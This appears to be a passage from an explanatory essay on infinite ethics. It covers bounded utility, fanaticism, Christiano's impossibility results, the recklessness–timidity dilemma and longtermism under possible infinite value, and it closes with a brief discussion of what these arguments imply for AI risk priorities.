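|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility u(W) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |

Every finite W has a utility below 1, so we can assign 1 to an infinite total. A guaranteed W of 9,900 has an expected utility of 0.99. A one-in-a-million chance of infinite W, with zero otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.000001, about the same as a guaranteed W of 0.0001. The chance of infinite W would have to exceed 99 per cent to beat the guaranteed 9,900. Bounding utility this way stops fanaticism and makes the St Petersburg game worth no more than a guaranteed W of about 6.6.

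Bounding also prevents some cases of paralysis. Suppose W is infinite with probability p whatever anyone does. The infinite worlds then contribute p × 1 to the expected utility of every act, so the ranking of acts depends only on the finite worlds. This is similar to Bostrom's tie-break, but bounding doesn't give infinite value priority when an act changes p.

If W is *certainly* infinite, however, every act has a utility of 1, so nothing anyone does matters. All positively infinite worlds also tie, so the eternal lizard is as good as an infinite painless heaven. For a world with infinitely many people at 2 and infinitely many at −1, W is undefined, so the function can't be applied. One could bound the total good G and the total bad B separately, for example with G/(G + 100) − B/(B + 100). Bostrom considers a scheme of this kind and points out that it gives a canonically infinite world a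 finite value that nobody can change. In this example, that value is always 1 − 1, or zero.

A bounded function could also assign a number to each world directly, without using W. An infinite heaven might get 0.9 and the lizard 0.1. But better worlds need higher numbers, so we would already have to know how infinite worlds rank, and bounding the function doesn't settle that. Basu and Mitra's result also applies to bounded functions, so no bounded function can satisfy both Pareto and finite neutrality.

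Simplicity weighting is a direct assignment that satisfies Pareto by giving up neutrality. It gives more weight to locations that a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can specify more briefly. Carlsmith had heard the idea in conversation but couldn't find it written up. If the weights add up to 1 and each location's welfare lies between −1 and 1, the weighted total also lies between −1 and 1. For an endless row of rooms with one person in each, the weights might halve every two rooms.

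| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
| Welfare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | … |

The first four rooms contribute ¾, and the infinitely many miserable people in the later rooms subtract only ¼, so this world comes out better than an empty one. Weights that fall more slowly have the same problem if their sum is finite, because infinitely many people suffering far enough down the row still count for less than one happy person in the first room. The weights also distort finite worlds. If only four people exist and all are happy, moving them from rooms 5 to 8 into rooms 1 to 4 makes the world four times as good.

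The total also stays bounded only if the welfare in each room has a limit. If welfare runs 4, 4, 8, 8, 16, 16 and so on, every room contributes 1 and the sum is infinite. One suggestion is to treat momentary experiences as the locations, since there may be a limit to how good a moment can be. Carlsmith thinks this avoids the hypothetical case without answering it.

### Whether ethics can accept a bound

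Someone who declines Pascal's wager can easily accept a bound on utility, since their desire for heaven may be finite. Bostrom points out that aggregative ethics can't justify a bound this way, because it is committed to adding up value. With the function above, raising W from 0 to 100 adds 0.5, but raising it from 9,900 to 10,000 adds only about 0.0001. The same 100 units of welfare count about 5,000 times less because so much welfare already exists.

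Wilkinson's distinction between value and utility offers a partial reply. A world's value could still be the unbounded sum of the value of its parts, while a bounded function of that total governs choices under risk. This preserves aggregation as a view about which worlds are better, but gives up the claim that twice as much value justifies twice as much risk.

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, argues that unbounded utilities are incoherent even if every possible outcome is finite. He assumes an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. He also assumes a dominance principle, that replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better. These assumptions conflict. Suppose a lottery has prizes worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. If we replace each prize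 with an even chance of the next prize up or nothing, each replacement is an improvement, since a half chance of 3 is worth 1.5, a half chance of 9 is worth 4.5, and so on. By dominance, the new lottery should be better. But it gives the same chances of 3, 9, 27 and so on as the original, and a ½ chance of nothing in place of the ½ chance of 1, so it is worse.

| Prize | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
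| Original probability | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Probability after the replacements | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

By dominance, the new lottery is better than the original. But it is the original lottery with the prize of 1 replaced by nothing, so it must also be worse. Using hyperreals doesn't avoid this contradiction, because the argument depends only on how the lotteries are ranked, not on numerical values assigned to them.

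Alternating gains and losses cause even more trouble. Suppose the outcomes are 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with the same probabilities as before. If we group the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every group has a negative expected value, which makes the lottery worse than getting nothing. But if we leave the first outcome by itself and pair up the rest, every group has a positive expected value, which makes the same lottery better than getting nothing.

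Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs showed in 2021 how such preferences can lead to a foreseeable loss. Suppose someone holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game and is about to learn what it has won. Whatever the prize is, it will be finite, so they will then pay $100 to exchange it for a new ticket. Before learning the result, though, they prefer the ticket they have to a new one that costs $100. They can foresee this, so they would pay $50 not to find out what they had won.

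These arguments all involve lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* replies that unbounded utilities are harmless if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, the prizes 1, 3, 9 and so on cause no trouble if each is a quarter as likely as the one before, since the expected value is then finite. This is correct, but the condition restricts our beliefs as well as our values. Christiano thinks that anyone who takes unbounded utilities seriously should give some probability to facing a St Petersburg game, which makes the expected value infinite again. He later became more willing to give up dominance, though he still finds that jarring. The arguments therefore make a strong case for bounding utility, but rejecting dominance for infinite lotteries avoids their conclusion.

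### The costs of a bound

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that avoiding fanaticism has unwelcome consequences even when all the prizes are finite. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent. But after 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹.

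Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every swap reckless, because such a person will give up any guaranteed good for a tiny chance of a large enough finite one. They call someone timid who refuses a swap no matter how large the next prize is. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. For anyone who maximises expected value, being timid amounts to putting an upper bound on value.

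The function u(W) illustrates timidity. If W is the number of happy years, the dying person accepts the first five swaps and reaches a prize of 100,000 years, worth about 0.999001. The sixth swap offers a million years, but the extra risk lowers its worth to about 0.9989. No prize would justify that risk, since even an infinite one would be worth just 0.999. A different function would move the stopping point, but every bounded function that increases with W has one. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower bound on value, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

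A bound can also make remote history relevant to present choices. Suppose we can either add 100 units of welfare for certain or take an even chance of adding 1,000. If no other welfare exists, the certain gain is better, with an expected utility of 0.5 against about 0.45 for the gamble. If the ancient Egyptians had a total of 900 units, the gamble is better, with 0.925 against 0.909. We would have to study ancient Egypt to choose, though nothing we do can affect its people. Wilkinson adapts this objection from Derek Parfit and finds it more persuasive than the argument from a chain of small trades.

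Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, defends recklessness in rescues without assuming that we should maximise expected value. A boat can either save one person on a small island for certain, or try to save four people on a large island, which it has a one-in-three chance of reaching. Suppose that each of the five is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Each person then has a 3/15 chance of survival if the boat heads for the small island and a 4/15 chance if it heads for the large one, so heading for the large island is better for everyone. It shouldn't matter which people are on which island, so heading for the large island is still better when we know who is where. The same reasoning works for any positive chance of reaching the large island, however small, if enough people are on it.

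But Kowalczyk's argument fails once infinitely many people could be at risk. In his example, each of two rescue plans saves one person with probability 1/3, two people with probability 2/9, four with probability 4/27, and so on. The plans save the same number of people in every case, so they seem equally good. Yet the first plan gives every person a better chance than the second. The first person in line is certain to survive under the first plan and certain to die under the second, the next has a 2/3 chance rather than 1/3, and the two after that each have a 4/9 chance rather than 2/9. This resembles the conflict between Pareto and neutrality, but it concerns people's chances of survival.

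Kowalczyk suggests that our concept of "better" may not settle which principle fails in such cases, and that recklessness in finite rescues holds either way. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson also defends the argument about ancient Egypt against objections from Russell and Zachary Goodsell. The restriction to finitely many people weakens the case against a bound, since we can't rule out the infinite cases in which Kowalczyk's principles conflict. But a defender of bounded utility still has to explain why the right choice depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

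## Longtermism and AI priorities when infinite value is possible

Longtermism is the view that, in many important decisions, the best option depends mainly on effects on the far future. The simplest argument for it relies on adding up value with no upper bound. Human civilisation could last for billions of years and spread across much of the reachable universe. If everyone's welfare counts equally, and a change in probability matters in proportion to the stakes, then slightly raising the chance of a good long-run future can outweigh anything an act does for people alive now.

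Infinite value threatens this argument because it makes the total infinite or undefined whatever anyone does. In a chapter of *Essays on longtermism* (2025), Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that longtermism survives if our acts predictably affect only a finite part of an infinite universe. They are less sure about acts with infinite effects.

### The part of the universe we can affect

Arntzenius's proposal and its main rivals share a rule that extends additivity from worlds to lotteries. For each location, the rule multiplies every possible level of value by its probability under the first act minus its probability under the second. The first act is better if the products have a positive sum regardless of the order in which they are added. A location with the same probabilities under both acts contributes zero, so the rule can ignore such locations even if there are infinitely many.

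In an example from Tarsney and Wilkinson, each act has two equally likely outcomes, shown here as heads and tails.

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1, heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Act 1, tails | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Act 2, heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Act 2, tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| **Difference in expected value** | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | … |

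From location 4 onwards, every location has an even chance of 1 or 0 under both acts. Act 1 is therefore better by 1, just as it would be if only the first three locations existed. The rule gives the same answer if the choice of act changes which locations get 1. For example, location 4 might get 1 on heads under act 1 and on tails under act 2, but its chances would be the same.

Physics seems to limit how far and for how long we can affect the universe. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) point out in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that the universe's expansion is accelerating, so nothing sent from Earth can ever reach places now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away, although the observable universe extends to about 46.5 billion light-years. Life inside the reachable region should also end at the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains.

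Random fluctuations might still produce conscious "Boltzmann brains" forever after that. Our acts might change which ones appear, since even a slight change in gravity could affect the fluctuations. But nobody can predict how, so each possible brain has the same probability whichever act we choose, and they all drop out under the shared rule. Sandberg and Manheim mention one exception, an act that destroyed space-time, which would prevent any of these brains from forming.

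### When physics allows infinite effects

Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or build computers that perform infinitely many operations in a finite time and simulate infinitely many minds. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider this improbable but not impossible. If its probability is above zero, then raising humanity's chance of surviving this century also slightly raises the chance that infinitely many people will exist, whereas everyday choices, such as what to have for breakfast, probably don't affect that chance. The hardest problems of infinite ethics may therefore arise specifically in the decisions that longtermism is about.

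Some of these decisions are still easy. Suppose everyone in an infinite future population would have a life worth 1, and an act raises the chance of that population existing from 50 to 51 per cent. The act adds 0.01 in expected value for each possible person, and these gains sum to infinity in any order, so the act is better, and no finite loss could outweigh it. Since the infinite population would almost certainly lie in the far future, such cases strengthen longtermism, though they also make it fanatical.

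In three other cases, the shared rule gives no verdict:

- An act makes an infinite population likelier to exist, but its members' lives alternate between 1 and −1.
- An act changes *which* people make up such a mixed population.
- An act makes it 1 percentage point likelier that welfare in an infinite population will run 2, 6, 2, 6, … instead of 3, 4, 3, 4, …

In the third case, half the people lose 0.01 in expectation and the other half gain 0.02, so the total again depends on the order of addition. Expansionism could favour the unequal pattern if the people were evenly spaced, but only by giving weight to people's locations.

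The choice of locations matters here too. Suppose an act would help infinitely many future humans and harm infinitely many animals. If the locations are individuals, the interests of two infinite groups conflict. If they are places, a human in one outcome may occupy the same place as an animal in another, and the conflict may disappear.

Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinite effects will probably either support longtermism or leave many options incomparable. If incomparability were widespread, they think many people would sensibly abandon the totalist view behind the argument for longtermism. Alternatives include giving less weight to later welfare, favouring people close to the agent, counting only people who will exist whatever the agent does, and ignoring tiny probabilities. All of these weaken the case for longtermism, and Tarsney and Wilkinson think they have worse drawbacks than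 extending totalism to infinite cases. But they admit that nobody yet knows what the correct extension is.

### The case for a finite limit

Sandberg and Manheim argue that the value relevant to any decision is finite unless current physics is wrong in specific ways. By one standard estimate, the reachable universe can store at most about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits of information. It therefore has finitely many distinguishable states, so the best is only a finite number of steps above the worst. This limit still allows an enormous amount of value, so it doesn't undermine the ordinary case for longtermism.

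The argument is meant to cover even someone who considers one good infinitely better than another. Suppose a world can hold at most nine blueberries and nine bananas, and someone prefers one banana to any number of blueberries. Scoring each blueberry 1 and each banana 10 captures that preference exactly. But if they also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a banana to nine blueberries, the banana must score more than nine million. No finite score works if they prefer any chance of a banana, however small, to nine blueberries.

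Sandberg and Manheim propose a minimum probability below which a decision-maker can ignore an outcome. They argue that a probability is meaningless for decisions if no evidence could convince the decision-maker that the outcome had occurred. But the minimum they suggest is about one in 10 to the power of 4 × 10¹²². Any reasonable probability that current physics is wrong is far higher, so the minimum doesn't exclude infinite effects.

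Sandberg and Manheim accept that such doubt is reasonable, but question whether expected value should decide what to do about it. A person might prefer a certain $100 to a 60 per cent chance of $200, yet take the gamble if similar offers kept coming, because the results would tend to even out. We can't gamble repeatedly on the laws of physics, so the results can't even out there. This is a reason to resist fanaticism, but it doesn't show that infinite value is impossible. Sandberg and Manheim concede that any chance of error in their argument makes the expected value infinite. One of them wrote in a later review of *The Upper Limit of Value* (2021), the online post presenting the paper, that the work settles whether we need to think about infinite value in the real world. Their concession makes that claim too strong.

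In the comments on *On infinite ethics*, Manheim and Carlsmith argued about whether infinite value matters in practice. Carlsmith agrees that the region we can causally affect is probably finite, but thinks infinite value still matters for two reasons. We should have some credence in unknown physics, and we may also have acausal influence, meaning our choices are relevant to distant agents who choose as we do, without any causal link.

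Manheim replies that decision-makers have limited time, and that ideas that are fun to write papers about attract attention even when they are implausible. He therefore wants stronger evidence for them than a non-zero probability. He also distrusts intuitions about cases far outside ordinary experience, comparing them to an image classifier trained only on small black cats, which rejects a large grey cat and accepts a small black dog. This warning is fair for eternal lizards, but acausal influence doesn't require exotic physics.

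### Acausal influence and class action

Carlsmith imagines someone deciding whether to spend $5,000 on saving a life or on a family holiday. If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many similar people facing similar choices. Donating is strong evidence that those people donate too. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, therefore treats the donation as saving infinitely many lives and sacrificing infinitely many holidays.

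On this view, even everyday choices have infinite effects. There are infinitely many gains and losses, so the shared rule can't determine whether the donation is better. Expansionism can determine this if each large region contains about as many saved lives as lost holidays. Tarsney and Wilkinson add that even a little credence in such a decision theory might be enough to give our choices infinite stakes.

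Bostrom's related idea, class action, evaluates the combined acts of all a person's copies throughout the universe, whom he calls "YOU", rather than one person's act. One rescue can't change an infinite world's value density. But if YOU rescue a drowning child wherever a copy has the chance, and the copies are spread fairly evenly, the density rises by a finite amount. Another version evaluates the general acceptance of a moral rule. The world's total value is still undefined in both versions, so class action must be combined with a measure such as density to end paralysis.

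Bostrom hopes that class action would also reduce fanaticism. The link between one rescue and infinitely many others is much stronger than any link between our acts and a deity or a future technology, so ordinary reasons would usually prevail. But he recognises that larger infinities could override them again, unless we ignored those as well. The copies would also be extremely far apart, so each choice would change the density only very slightly, and an unlikely scenario that changed it far more could still have the higher expected value.

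Sandberg and Manheim object that people usually defend these decision theories by their good results, so it seems perverse to them to use the theories against the kind of consequentialism that justified them. They also note that the whole universe may be finite. But it may equally be infinite, and they concede that giving some probability to the relevant assumptions can bring infinite value back. Acausal influence is therefore harder to dismiss than unknown physics, at least for someone who takes evidential decision theory seriously. Carlsmith does, and tentatively favours some theory of this general kind.

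Carlsmith doubts the argument that acausal influence would change our priorities little because improving one's own surroundings would also improve infinitely many similar places. Our choices might also be correlated with those of very different beings, and he expects that taking them into account would lead to strange priorities.

### Helping civilisation become wise and capable

Carlsmith thinks comparing infinite universes is a bigger problem than fanaticism. Even a fanatic has to choose between one infinite universe and another, and adding up happiness doesn't settle which is better. Carlsmith concludes that no simple utilitarianism can answer every ethical question by maximising expected happiness, although the best theory might still resemble utilitarianism in finite cases. Other ethical theories face the same choices.

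Defenders of longtermism often start from the premise that a person's position in time doesn't matter. Expansionism, which Carlsmith tentatively favours, makes this premise harder to treat as obvious, because it makes positions in space and time matter a great deal. As he points out, this doesn't imply that people matter more if they are nearer to us.

Carlsmith doesn't think a few more papers will solve the problems of infinite ethics. Even a theory that handled infinite populations whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on might fail for larger infinities. He advises helping humanity reach a future with far greater understanding and the ability to act on it, then letting our successors decide what to do about infinite value. He would worry about anyone who left a job reducing biological risks to try to break out of a simulation.

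Bostrom made a similar argument in 2011 on behalf of people who give infinite value priority through the extended decision rule. Suppose the most likely source of infinite value is that our descendants discover new physics and create infinitely many people. Under this rule, we should then increase the chance that they gain this power and use it for good. Ending world hunger seems more likely to help with that than committing genocide, so the rule would roughly agree with ordinary morality.

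Bostrom calls this an empirical stabilising assumption because it is a claim about the world that keeps the theory's advice from becoming too strange. In a theological version, God will give everyone eternal life if humanity as a whole behaves well enough, and will otherwise end the world. Bostrom doesn't commit to either assumption.

Carlsmith's advice relies less on a guess about where infinite value would come from, since a wiser civilisation could investigate that for itself. Bostrom's rule can also support such research, including indirectly through a fairer and better educated society. But both arguments depend on the assumption that present efforts can make future people wiser as well as more powerful.

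Carlsmith also questions how many resources a wise civilisation would want. Total utilitarians often treat a one-in-a-billion chance of controlling a billion galaxies as being as good as a guarantee of one galaxy. This assumes that value grows in proportion to resources, which he doubts for infinite projects. If one galaxy were enough to create an infinite universe, the guarantee would be much better. He allows that more resources could still help, perhaps in building more powerful computers or bargaining with aliens.

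### What follows for AI

Bostrom, Tarsney and Wilkinson, and Carlsmith don't derive priorities about AI from infinite value. Doing so requires a further premise, that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If it could, Carlsmith's advice would support reducing that risk, because this would make a wise and capable future more likely.

But a powerful future civilisation could also produce infinite harm. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 2 per cent chance of creating only infinite good and a 1 per cent chance of creating only infinite bad, while extinction rules out both. Bostrom's rule then favours survival, but it favours extinction if the two chances are reversed. If the civilisation would create both infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, Tarsney and Wilkinson's shared rule doesn't determine whether making that outcome more likely is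 an improvement. Making every life in such a population better would clearly be an improvement. The possibility of infinite value is therefore a firmer reason to improve how a powerful civilisation would treat people than to ensure that one exists.

Losing control to AI might not remove infinite value from the future. AI systems could create infinite populations, and their aims would then help determine whether the results were good or bad. Human control is better only if humans would use that power more wisely or be more likely to correct their mistakes.

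The argument also doesn't rank AI above other threats. Suppose the same money could reduce either the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in a million or the chance of an equally permanent collapse from a pandemic by two in a million. If both would destroy the same infinite prospects, the pandemic work is better, even if AI is the larger risk overall. The comparison depends on how much each effort changes the probabilities, which can't be inferred from the infinite stakes.

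Carlsmith doubts that infinite projects need ever more galaxies. If they don't, AI developers have less reason to risk a catastrophe to secure a larger share of the future.

The case for working on AI may not depend on infinite value. A participant in the 2025 forum thread *is there actually a standard or convincing response to david* wrote that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, had gone "all in" on AI risk partly because of longtermist arguments. But they conceded that AI safety work might be worth its cost just for the lives it could save among people alive today.
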